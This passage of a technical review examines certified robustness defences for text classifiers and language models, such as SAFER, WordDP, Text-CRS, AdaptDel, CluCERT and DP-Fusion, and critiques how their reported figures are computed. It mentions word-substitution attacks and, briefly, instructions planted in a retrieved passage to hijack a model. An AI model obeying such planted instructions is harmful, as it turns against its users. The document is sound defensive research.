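Training penalises the sum of the matrix's entries. Bouri and Saoud derive the matrix for LSTMs, CNNs and S4, a state-space model that updates a running summary of the text with linear equations. On IMDB, the penalty cut the sum for a bidirectional LSTM from 96.50 to 45.33. Each pass through the training data took 25 seconds, compared with nearly five minutes for interval bounds.

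The paper describes 84.3% as the method's "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, but this figure is the LSTM's accuracy under PSO, a search attack that keeps a population of candidate texts, and doesn't come from the inequality above. Under PWWS, the same network was 76.8% accurate. If both attacks used only substitutions that a certificate covered, the certified accuracy couldn't exceed 76.8%.

Bouri and Saoud report 90.6% accuracy for BERT under TextFooler. They use BERT to produce the word vectors and train another network on top with the penalty, so the matrix doesn't limit how far a swap can move BERT's own output. They compare this result with 84.4% for Text-CRS, which matches a figure in Zhang and colleagues' paper. That figure is the share of reviews certified in a set of altered reviews that had all fooled an undefended BERT. Bouri and Saoud measured accuracy under attack, starting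 from 500 reviews sampled from the test set, so the two percentages measure different kinds of success on different groups of texts.

*S-GBT*, from June 2026, extends the method to second derivatives, which measure how quickly the first derivatives change. It covers LSTMs and CNNs. Its tensor T limits the second derivative for every pair of input coordinates, and the new limit on the movement of output i is

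Σ_j M_ij · |δ_j| + ½ · Σ_j Σ_k T_ijk · |δ_j| · |δ_k|.

This guarantee can never be tighter than the limit from M alone, because the extra term is never negative. The paper nevertheless presents the guarantee as tighter. If every second derivative in the example above is at most 0.0001, the extra term is 0.18 and the total rises from 0.6 to 0.78.

A second-order term would help if the linear term used the actual derivatives at the original text instead of the largest possible ones. If the actual derivatives were 0.004 in the example, the linear term would be 0.24 and the total 0.42. This works for smooth networks, but not for CNNs that keep only the largest response from each filter, because swapping a word can abruptly change which part of the text produces that response.

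*S-GBT* also takes its "certified" scores from attacks. On Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions in ten topics, it reports 90.7% for a CNN that was only 63.3% accurate on unaltered text. This is possible because the test kept only texts that the network had already classified correctly. The scores for older defences match those in Bouri and Saoud's paper, where the attacks ran on randomly sampled test texts. To put the scores on roughly the same scale, we can multiply each *S-GBT* score by the network's ordinary accuracy:

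| Data and network | *S-GBT* under PSO, correct texts only | *S-GBT* under PSO, all texts (estimate) | Growth bound matrix under PSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 92.3% | 73.3% | 84.3% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 92.4% | 81.7% | 84.3% |
| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 90.7% | 57.4% | 67.3% |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 89.8% | 59.6% | 68.6% |

The same adjustment also puts *S-GBT* behind the earlier method under the other two attacks, so the reported improvement of up to 23.4 points seems to come from changing which texts are counted.

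### SAFER against interval bounds

Ye and colleagues compared SAFER with interval bounds under the same rules. The attacker could replace every word, and the synonym lists contained all words with a similarity of at least 0.8.

| Defence | Model | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds (Jia and colleagues' method) | CNN | 79.74% | 14.00% |
| Interval bounds (Po-Sen Huang and colleagues' method) | CNN | 78.74% | 12.36% |
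| SAFER | CNN | 81.16% | 24.92% |
| SAFER | CNN that reads characters | 82.03% | not tested |
| SAFER | BERT | 87.35% | not tested |

These are all certified accuracies. On IMDB, SAFER leads the better interval method by 1.42 points, or about 18 of the 1,250 test reviews. Each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the two methods are close to tied. SAFER's lead on Amazon is much clearer because it is larger and the test used 6,500 reviews.

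The Amazon scores are low partly because the task has five labels. Four-star and five-star reviews may contain much the same words, so the top label often leads by only a small margin.

SAFER's main advantage is that it can use a better base classifier. Replacing the CNN with BERT raised certified accuracy on IMDB by 6.19 points, several times SAFER's lead over interval bounds. SAFER also needed fewer passes through the training data, 10 instead of 60 on IMDB and 20 instead of 100 on Amazon. However, it needs more computation at prediction time, when it has to classify thousands of random copies of each text.

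The number of possible replacements for each word, K, also makes a large difference. Ye and colleagues tested five values with a CNN on IMDB:

| K | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% | 22.89 |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% | 11.16 |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% | 6.93 |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% | 4.85 |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% | 2.41 |

With K = 20, the classifier is accurate, but neighbouring words share too few replacements for many of its predictions to be certified. Raising K to 100 lowers ordinary accuracy by less than half a point and raises certified accuracy by more than 15 points. With K = 1,000, nearly every correct prediction is certified, but the random copies differ so much from the original that the classifier makes many more mistakes.

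Ye and colleagues argue that SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler must be at least 87.35%, its certified accuracy with BERT. This follows only if TextFooler takes all its substitutes from SAFER's lists. Bouri and Saoud list accuracies under TextFooler on IMDB of 9.5% for SAFER with BERT and 22.0% for RanMASK. The 9.5% doesn't contradict SAFER's certificate, which covers only substitutes from its lists.

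### WordDP's accuracy on attacked texts

Wang and colleagues tested WordDP on IMDB and on AG News, a collection of short news articles in four topics. Their base classifier was a single-layer LSTM that was 88.4% accurate on IMDB and 91.8% on AG News. They attacked it with PWWS and reported these scores:

| Defence | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| Interval bounds | 72.2% | 82.3% |
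| DNE | 82.3% | 90.9% |
| SAFER | 72.7% | 64.7% |
| WordDP | 97.2% | 71.9% |

Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE) is an uncertified defence that mixes each word's vector with those of its synonyms. Wang and colleagues also list interval bounds as an uncertified defence, which is a mistake because these bounds do certify predictions.

WordDP's scores are what Wang and colleagues call conditional accuracy, not certified accuracy. Conditional accuracy is the share of certified texts whose attacked versions WordDP classified correctly. If WordDP certified 100 of 1,000 reviews and correctly classified the attacked versions of 97, its conditional accuracy would be 97%, although those 97 make up only 9.7% of all the reviews.

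The table compares WordDP's highest conditional accuracy over several settings with ordinary accuracy under attack for interval bounds and DNE. This favours WordDP, because a larger ε raises conditional accuracy but reduces the number of certified texts. WordDP's advantage over SAFER may not depend entirely on this choice, since in Wang and colleagues' plots WordDP had both a higher certified share and higher conditional accuracy in some settings with L = 20 and L = 40.

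WordDP's reported accuracy on unaltered texts was also close to 100%, far above that of the LSTM inside it. Averaging over synonyms is unlikely to correct nearly all the LSTM's mistakes, so the test probably included only texts that the LSTM had classified correctly, as in *S-GBT*. If so, WordDP's certified accuracy on the whole test set would be lower than the plotted values.

The effect of L is also odd. A larger L is supposed to protect against more substitutions, but on AG News it usually increased certified accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the extra randomness makes the outputs harder to tell apart. In another experiment, a larger L reduced certified accuracy, which they explain by saying that it makes the certification condition harder to meet. But WordDP's condition depends only on ε and the averaged scores, so, unlike SAFER's, it doesn't require a bigger lead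 when L increases.

WordDP did better on attacked texts with more changed words. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of producing such texts with the PWWS attack. PWWS stops as soon as the LSTM's predicted label changes, so a text with 40 substitutions still had its original label after 39. Such a text is probably easier for WordDP to classify too.

### Why do certified texts fail?

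A valid certificate guarantees that a text keeps its label under any attack within the certificate's limits. Yet at its best settings, WordDP misclassified the attacked versions of 2.8% of its certified reviews and 28.1% of its certified news articles. Mistakes on the original texts can explain few of these failures, because WordDP's accuracy on those texts was close to 100%.

WordDP's faulty proof could be responsible, but the attack may also have used words that no certificate covered. Wang and colleagues describe building the defence's synonym sets from GloVe word vectors, whereas PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet and also replaces the names of people, places and other entities with similar ones.

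The results for SAFER suggest that mismatched word lists caused many of the failures. WordDP's best conditional accuracy on AG News was 71.9%, and the plots show SAFER below WordDP, so SAFER must have misclassified more than a quarter of the attacked versions of its own certified articles. SAFER's certificate is sound, so either the attack used words outside SAFER's lists or Wang and colleagues made an error when they reran SAFER.

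The lengths of the texts also suggest that the gap in WordDP's proof is not the main cause of the failures. The gap matters less for short texts, where L can cover more of the words. In Zhang and colleagues' data, AG News articles average 43 words and IMDB reviews average 215. We would therefore expect the gap to cause more failures on IMDB, but the failure rate was ten times higher on AG News. News articles also contain many names, which a list of synonyms may not cover. The comparison between datasets is only suggestive, because their best scores may come from different settings.

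An attack that takes words only from the defence's own lists and makes at most L substitutions could separate the two causes. If a certified text still changed its label, the certificate would be wrong, apart from rare sampling errors.

### Is WordDP really 30 times faster?

Wang and colleagues measured the average time needed to certify one text and return its label. WordDP took 6.25 seconds on IMDB and 3.21 on AG News, while SAFER took 230.35 and 96.68. WordDP was about 37 times faster on IMDB and 30 times faster on AG News. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to SAFER having to calculate how much the sets of possible replacements overlap.

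With SAFER, the defender can compute each word's overlap once for the whole vocabulary and store it, because the overlap depends only on that word and the lists. For 50,000 words with 20 synonyms each, this means comparing a million pairs of sets of up to 100 words, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. To certify a review, the defender then looks up one number for each word and multiplies them.

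The other time-consuming step is running the classifier. Both defences run it once for each random copy, so neither is obviously faster per copy. At a thousand classifications a second, the 5,000 copies that Ye and colleagues use would take five seconds, not 230.

The number of copies could also explain the difference in speed. The main text of Wang and colleagues' paper reports the running times but not how many copies each method used. If SAFER used 5,000 and WordDP used 136, for example, that alone would make WordDP about 37 times faster.

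SAFER may need fewer copies than WordDP for the same prediction. Suppose there are two labels, the leading one has an average score of 0.98, and three words in the text have an overlap of 0.9 while the rest have an overlap of 1. SAFER's published formula can then certify the prediction at 99% confidence with 61 copies, while WordDP's published condition at ε = 1 requires about 305. The measured times therefore don't show that WordDP's method is faster.

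### Text-CRS, SAFER and CISS

Zhang and colleagues compared Text-CRS with SAFER and CISS on 500 texts from each of three datasets, at three levels of noise. The noise level sets how many words are on each list, from 50 to 250. On IMDB, they report these certified accuracies:

| Noise | SAFER, LSTM | Text-CRS, LSTM | SAFER, BERT | CISS, BERT | Text-CRS, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 77.8% | 84.0% | 86.4% | 84.8% | 89.6% |
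| Medium | 77.6% | 81.6% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 83.6% |
| High | 77.0% | 78.8% | 75.8% | 84.0% | 78.8% |

Across all three datasets, Text-CRS scored higher than SAFER in 17 of 18 comparisons and higher than CISS in eight of nine. CISS was 5.2 points ahead on IMDB at high noise, and SAFER was 0.2 points ahead, or one text in 500, with an LSTM on Amazon at low noise. The Text-CRS paper states that Text-CRS did better in every setting, but its full results include these two exceptions.

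The table of results omits the size of attack that the certificates cover. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm returns a certificate whenever the lower limit on the leading label's score is above one half. If the table counts all of these, it includes certificates that cover no substitution. With low noise and two labels, a lower limit of 0.51 covers an attack of only 0.2 steps, but the closest synonym is one step away. Covering that synonym requires a lower limit of 0.548, and covering a swap to any word on a 50-word list requires 0.996.

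If SAFER's scores in the same table cover the replacement of every word, as they do in Ye and colleagues' tests, the table compares very different guarantees. Zhang and colleagues also plot Text-CRS's certified accuracy against attack size. It declines as the attack grows and then drops abruptly to zero. With stronger noise, this drop occurs at a larger attack size. A fair comparison would need similar curves for all three defences, with attacks measured in the same way.

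Zhang and colleagues also tested the defences on texts that TextFooler had altered to fool an undefended model. Text-CRS certified an average of 88.0% of these, SAFER 86.5% and CISS 57.5%. Text-CRS's 1.5-point lead over SAFER on substitution is much smaller than the 64% improvement over earlier methods reported in the paper's summary. That figure is an average over five attacks, and it counts SAFER's certified accuracy as zero on the four that reorder, insert or delete words, which SAFER's certificate doesn't cover.

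SAFER's score varies widely between papers. With BERT on IMDB, Ye and colleagues report 87.35%, Zhang and colleagues report between 75.8% and 86.4%, and Zhao and colleagues report 69.2%. This range of 18 points is larger than most of the differences between defences, so scores from different papers can't be compared. Datasets with the same name can also differ. SAFER certified at least 80% of Zhang and colleagues' Amazon reviews, which are sorted into two classes, but under 25% of Ye and colleagues' Amazon reviews, which are sorted into five.

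### Which scores can be compared?

The table brings together the main results for IMDB. A "run" means classifying one text once.

| Defence and source | Model | Attack size | Basis of the score | Score | Cost per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, Jia and colleagues | CNN | Every word, up to eight neighbours each | Proof | 74.2% certified | One pass with limits |
| Interval bounds, Ye and colleagues | CNN | Every word, similarity of at least 0.8 | Proof | 79.74% certified | One pass with limits |
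| SAFER, Ye and colleagues | CNN | Every word, similarity of at least 0.8 | Proof at 99% confidence | 81.16% certified | 5,000 runs |
| SAFER, Ye and colleagues | BERT | Every word, similarity of at least 0.8 | Proof at 99% confidence | 87.35% certified | 5,000 runs |
| SAFER and CISS, Zhao and colleagues | BERT | Every word | Proof with sampling | 69.2% and 76.5% certified | Many runs |
| Text-CRS at low noise, Zhang and colleagues | BERT | Not stated | Proof that can fail | 89.6% reported as certified | 100,100 runs |
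| WordDP, Wang and colleagues | LSTM | Up to L words, at most 40 | Attack on texts with a faulty certificate | 97.2% conditional accuracy | 6.25 seconds |
| Growth bound matrix, Bouri and Saoud | LSTM | Texts found by PWWS | Attack | 76.8% under attack | One run |
| *S-GBT* | LSTM | Texts found by PWWS | Attack | 86.1% of correct texts, or about 76% of all texts | One run |

Ye and colleagues' two CNN rows give the fairest comparison because they have the same task, attacker and synonym lists. SAFER's BERT row shows how much a better base classifier adds. Zhao and colleagues' scores for SAFER and CISS are also comparable with each other.

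The 74.2% that Jia and colleagues reported isn't directly comparable with the 79.74% that Ye and colleagues measured for the same method. Besides limiting each word to eight neighbours, Jia and colleagues used a language model to exclude substitutions that made the text much less probable. The last two rows are roughly comparable after the adjustment for correct texts, but neither contains a certified accuracy. RanMASK isn't in the table because it covers any replacement word, not only listed ones.

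## Do these guarantees cover real attackers and large language models?

These guarantees cover only part of what real attackers do. A certificate against substitution applies only to words on the defender's synonym list. Certificates for inserted and deleted words now exist, but on film reviews they cover only about three edits on average. Random masking can certify a large language model, but CluCERT, a December 2025 method built for such models, doesn't prove the robustness it reports.

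### Words outside the list

Attackers don't have to use the defender's synonyms. Jia and colleagues' certificates allow up to eight alternatives for each word, while the TextFooler attack uses up to 50. With 20 replaceable words, those limits give about 10^19 and 10^34 possible texts, respectively.

A list that misses only a few of the attacker's words can still miss most attacks, because one unlisted word is enough to void the certificate. In SAFER, for example, the new word's perturbation set may have nothing in common with the old one's, and then the two texts share no random copies. TextFooler changed about 6% of the words in IMDB reviews, or about 13 words in a review of average length. If a defender's list contained 90% of the replacements TextFooler chose, and the choices were independent, it would cover all 13 only 25% of the time.

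Longer lists are more realistic, but they make certificates harder to obtain. When Zhang and colleagues lengthened the lists from 50 words to 250, SAFER's certified accuracy with BERT fell from 92.0% to 87.2% on AG News and by more than ten points on IMDB.

Longer lists also include worse synonyms. Zhang and colleagues used a 2023 version of ChatGPT to check whether texts that had fooled a classifier still meant the same as the originals. Among the texts altered by TextFooler, 85% of the IMDB reviews passed this check but only 58% of the AG News articles did, although all of them had already passed an automatic similarity check. If ChatGPT's judgements are roughly right, a list broad enough to cover every TextFooler attack would sometimes require the classifier to keep its label after the meaning had changed.

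### Reordered, inserted and deleted words

Text-CRS has a separate certificate for each of these edits. To defend against reordering, it divides the words into random groups and shuffles each group. If one group contains the whole text, every ordering of the words produces the same distribution of shuffled copies, so no reordering can change the label as long as the top label has any lead over the others. With full shuffling, BERT had a certified accuracy of 91.8% on IMDB, about the same as its ordinary accuracy of 91.5%, so BERT needs little information about word order for this task.

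With smaller groups, the certificate is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues measure an attack by the total number of places the words move, and their limit is λ(pA − pB), where λ is half the group size in their experiments. For a 200-word text in groups of 50, scores of pA = 0.6 and pB = 0.4 give a limit of five places. Swapping two neighbouring words moves them only two places in total, which is within the limit. But by this report's calculation, if all the words are different, at least 38% of the copies of the altered text have an order that the original could not produce. For some base classifier, this swap would therefore reduce the leading score from 0.60 to about 0.37.

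For insertion, Text-CRS shuffles the whole text and adds Gaussian noise to the word vectors. The text has a fixed length, so an inserted word pushes another word, or a blank, off the end. The certificate holds only if the total distance between the new vectors and the ones they displace, measured as the square root of the sum of squared distances, stays within a limit. With noise of standard deviation 1.5 and scores of 0.99 and 0.01, the limit is 3.49. This would cover five insertions if each inserted word were 1.5 away from the word it displaced, but the attacker can choose more distant words.

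*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) says that certificates of this kind typically don't cover even one arbitrary edit. So the 84.0% certified accuracy that Text-CRS reports on IMDB at this noise level doesn't mean that 84.0% of reviews are safe from one inserted word.

To certify against word deletion, Text-CRS blanks out words at random and shuffles the text. The number of deletions it can certify against falls as texts get longer. A simpler method, which deletes words without shuffling the rest, avoids this dependence on length and also covers insertions and substitutions.

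### Random deletion

RS-Del introduced this method in 2023, mainly for detecting malicious software, and CERT-ED applied it to text in 2024. The defence deletes each word independently with probability p, closes the gaps and classifies what remains. It repeats this many times and returns the most common label. The certificate covers attacks up to a certain edit distance, which is the number of words the attacker inserts, deletes or replaces.

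Suppose the attacker deletes r words. A random copy of the original text loses those same words with probability p^r, and in that case it has the same distribution as a random copy of the altered text. So the attack can make no outcome more than 1/p^r times as likely. This is pure differential privacy in one direction, with e^ε = 1/p^r. If the leading label scored μ before the attack, the other labels scored 1 − μ in total. The attack can raise that total to at most (1 − μ)/p^r, so the leading label still scores at least 1 − (1 − μ)/p^r.

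Huang and colleagues give a formula that covers all three edits, apart from a tiny rounding term. The table uses this formula with p = 0.9, μ = 0.95 and two labels.

| Edit | Lowest leading score after r edits | After three edits | Most edits covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | μ − (1 − p^r) | 0.679 | 5 |
| Insert | p^r · μ | 0.693 | 6 |
| Delete | 1 − (1 − μ)/p^r | 0.931 | 21 |

An attacker who can mix the three does best by only replacing words, so the certificate covers an edit distance of five.

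A single deletion rate doesn't suit every text. Removing 90% of a 500-word review leaves about 50 words, but removing 90% of a 20-word review leaves two. AdaptDel therefore raises the rate for longer texts. For a text of n words, the rate is

max(p₀, 1 − k/n),

where p₀ is a minimum rate and k is the number of words to keep on average in longer texts. On IMDB, p₀ is 0.9 and k is 23, so a 460-word review loses 95% of its words.

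An attacker who inserts or deletes words also changes the deletion rate, so Huang and colleagues account for this change in their proof. They find the longest sequence of words that the original and altered texts share, and compare how likely each text is to produce any given part of it. They then assume the worst classifier consistent with the observed scores. Because the rate depends only on length, the defender can check each combination of insertion, deletion and replacement counts up to the chosen distance, rather than every altered text.

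A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and uses the training data to find the best number of words to keep for each group. Huang and colleagues tested both versions with RoBERTa, a 2019 variant of BERT. Each cell in the table below gives ordinary accuracy, followed by the average number of edits that the certificate covers, with misclassified texts counted as zero.

| Defence | IMDB reviews | SpamAssassin emails | LUN news articles |
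|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| RanMASK (replacements only) | 86.9%, 2.33 | 97.7%, 5.09 | 97.9%, 4.83 |
| CERT-ED | 88.3%, 2.35 | 97.8%, 5.03 | 98.2%, 4.94 |
| AdaptDel | 88.0%, 2.86 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 97.9%, 5.65 |
| AdaptDel+ | 88.1%, 2.77 | 96.9%, 12.35 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

The gains are largest for spam and unreliable news, where long texts contain many clues to the right label. Huang and colleagues report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That increase corresponds to only about four more edits, because each edit multiplies the number of possible texts by roughly ten million.

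On IMDB, the average certificate covers far fewer edits than TextFooler typically makes. In a test on 200 reviews, TextFooler reduced AdaptDel's accuracy from 86.0% to 48.5%. On SpamAssassin, accuracy fell only from 96.0% to 94.0%.

Edit-distance certificates don't depend on a synonym list, but like RanMASK's, they cover edits that change the meaning, such as inserting "not". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a stand-in for attacks that preserve meaning.

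### Large language models as classifiers

Random masking and deletion use only a model's answers, so they work with a large language model that the defender can access only through a paid service. But the defender usually can't retrain such a model to read texts with most of the words missing.

Self-denoised smoothing, which Ji and colleagues introduced in 2024, masks random words, then has the model fill the gaps and classify the result. RanMASK's bound still holds as long as the model receives only the masked text. The drawback is the extra computation, because the model must write out a whole text for every masked copy.

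CluCERT, by Wang and colleagues (a different team from WordDP's), replaces this step with a cheaper one:

1. A language model ranks the words by importance, and the defence keeps a fixed number of the highest-ranked.
2. The defence masks random words in this shortened text and fills the gaps with synonyms from WordNet and similar sources.
3. BERT turns each copy into a vector. A clustering program groups the vectors, and the defence discards every copy outside the largest group.
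4. The language model classifies the remaining copies, and the most common answer wins.

Wang and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, with 1,000 copies of each text. The three tasks were sentiment in short film reviews (SST-2), news topics (AG News) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The table gives the average number of replaced words that each method is reported to certify.

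| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

CluCERT was also about 6.8 times as fast as self-denoised smoothing. With Vicuna, a smaller open model, attacks using misspellings and similar words still succeeded on 27% to 41% of texts.

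### Does CluCERT's guarantee hold?

The mathematics results give a reason to doubt these guarantees. CluCERT's theorem covers replacing any word with any other, including a number. If a problem asks for the cost of three apples at £2 each, replacing "three" with "five" should change the answer from £6 to £10, but a valid certificate for one replacement would mean that the model still answers £6. An average of 1.16 certified replacements means that some problems are certified for at least two, so either those certificates are wrong or the model would give wrong answers to the altered problems.

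One weakness of CluCERT is the stability factor γ, which it uses to shrink RanMASK's limit on how far a score can move. The proof defines γ as the highest probability, over all allowed attacks, that the model's answer changes when at least one altered word is visible. If the model always gives the same answer to the same text, this probability is zero or one in each case. γ is therefore one if any allowed attack changes an answer, so it normally can't shrink the limit. In practice, Wang and colleagues replace γ with the leading label's score on the original text. Like Zeng and colleagues' estimate of β in RanMASK, this is unsafe because attackers choose the most influential words. It also relaxes the test most when the model is least sure of its answer.

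The ranking step creates a separate problem because the certificate counts changes to the shortened text, whereas the attacker changes the full one. If the attacker replaces one word, the language model may rank the others differently, and four words in the shortened text may change when the certificate covers only three. The proof does not limit this effect. A defender could instead give every word in the vocabulary a fixed importance score. One replacement would then change the shortened text by at most one deletion and one insertion, and a certificate for edit distance could cover both.

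Discarding copies can also create false confidence. Suppose 60% of the copies of a 50-word text are classified as positive and 40% as negative, and the clusters separate the two. The defence keeps only the positive copies, so the vote is unanimous. With five words visible in each copy, CluCERT's test would certify six replacements. But under RanMASK's bound, two replacements could reduce the share of positive copies from 60% to 41%. The negative group would then be the largest, and the vote would be unanimously negative.

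Even without these steps, RanMASK's bound would fail because the synonyms depend on the hidden words. This report concludes that neither γ nor the model's choice of words is reliable for an altered text. CluCERT's figures may be useful estimates of stability, but they aren't certificates. The figures for RanMASK and self-denoised smoothing in the same table share part of this problem, because Wang and colleagues added the ranking step to both.

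### Privacy mechanisms at prediction time

*DP-FUSION* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) applies differential privacy directly to a language model's output. The method is designed to paraphrase documents without revealing names and other personal details, but it also limits what an attacker can do with the protected words.

The defender first labels the sensitive words. For each new word of output, the model runs once with the labelled words and once without them, and each run gives a probability for every possible next word. DP-Fusion then mixes the two sets of probabilities. It gives the run with the labelled words as much weight as it can while keeping the mixture's Rényi divergence from the other run below a chosen limit, and draws the next word from the mixture.

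For a classifier that outputs a single word, this gives a robustness guarantee. With a limit of 0.01 on the divergence of order 2, the labelled words can change a label's probability by at most about 0.05. If "positive" has a probability of 0.70 without those words, it has at least 0.65 with them, whatever they are. This calculation isn't in the paper, but it follows from the definition of the divergence.

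The guarantee is much weaker for long outputs because the privacy loss adds up. For paraphrases of up to 900 tokens (words or parts of words), Thareja and colleagues report ε between 16 and 66. At ε = 16, a probability can change by a factor of almost nine million, so the bound is useless for a certificate.

DP-Fusion also can't stop an attacker who may replace any word, because the defender would have to label the entire text, and the run without labelled words would have nothing to classify. The method suits cases where the defender knows which part of the input is untrusted, such as a passage from a web search. When Thareja and colleagues planted instructions in one retrieved passage, the attack succeeded 51.2% of the time without the defence and never succeeded at their three strictest settings.

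### When are two texts neighbours?

*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) argues that differential privacy fits language badly because neighbouring texts have no natural definition. If any two conversations count as neighbours, the mechanism needs so much noise that its output is useless. If neighbours differ by one word, the surrounding text can still reveal the secret. Measuring similarity with word vectors doesn't solve this, since two texts can have similar vectors and different meanings.

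The paper doesn't suggest a way to define neighbours. DP-Fusion partly solves this by treating a document with and without a labelled group of words as neighbours. The defender still has to decide which words to label, and the guarantee doesn't cover any they miss.

Part of the objection doesn't apply to robustness. Ganesh and colleagues give the example of a mechanism that replaces a drug's name with that of a similar drug, which still reveals the user's likely illness. This doesn't matter for a robustness certificate, which only has to guarantee that the label stays the same under the attacker's permitted edits. Those edits also define exactly which texts count as neighbours. The concern about similarity still applies, because neither a synonym list nor an edit distance captures which texts have the same meaning.

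### What certification costs with a large model

The cost depends mostly on the number of calls to the model. The estimates below are for one 230-word review, with 300 tokens for the review and 50 for the instructions, at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens.

| Method | Copies | Tokens processed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | 1 | 350 | $0.00035 |
| CluCERT, if it kept every word | 1,000 | 350,000 | $0.35 |
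| Random deletion of 90% of the words | 5,000 | 400,000 | $0.40 |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | $1.00 |
| SAFER | 5,000 | 1,750,000 | $1.75 |
| Text-CRS | 100,100 | 35,000,000 | $35 |

Self-denoised smoothing needs two model calls for each copy, one of which generates the whole review. Many services charge more for output tokens, so its actual cost would probably be higher. Random deletion's 5,000 copies are cheap to process because each contains only about 23 words.

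AdaptDel certified an IMDB review in 2.9 seconds with RoBERTa on one graphics processor. If each call to a large model took one second, certifying one review with 5,000 consecutive calls would take 83 minutes, although a defender could run many calls at once. Certifying all 25,000 IMDB test reviews would take 125 million calls and cost about $10,000 at the assumed price.

A defender needs far fewer copies to cover only a few replacements. For a 50-word text with two possible labels and five words visible in each copy, certifying two replacements at 99% confidence takes 13 unanimous votes, after a few calls to choose the label. Certifying six replacements takes 365 unanimous votes.
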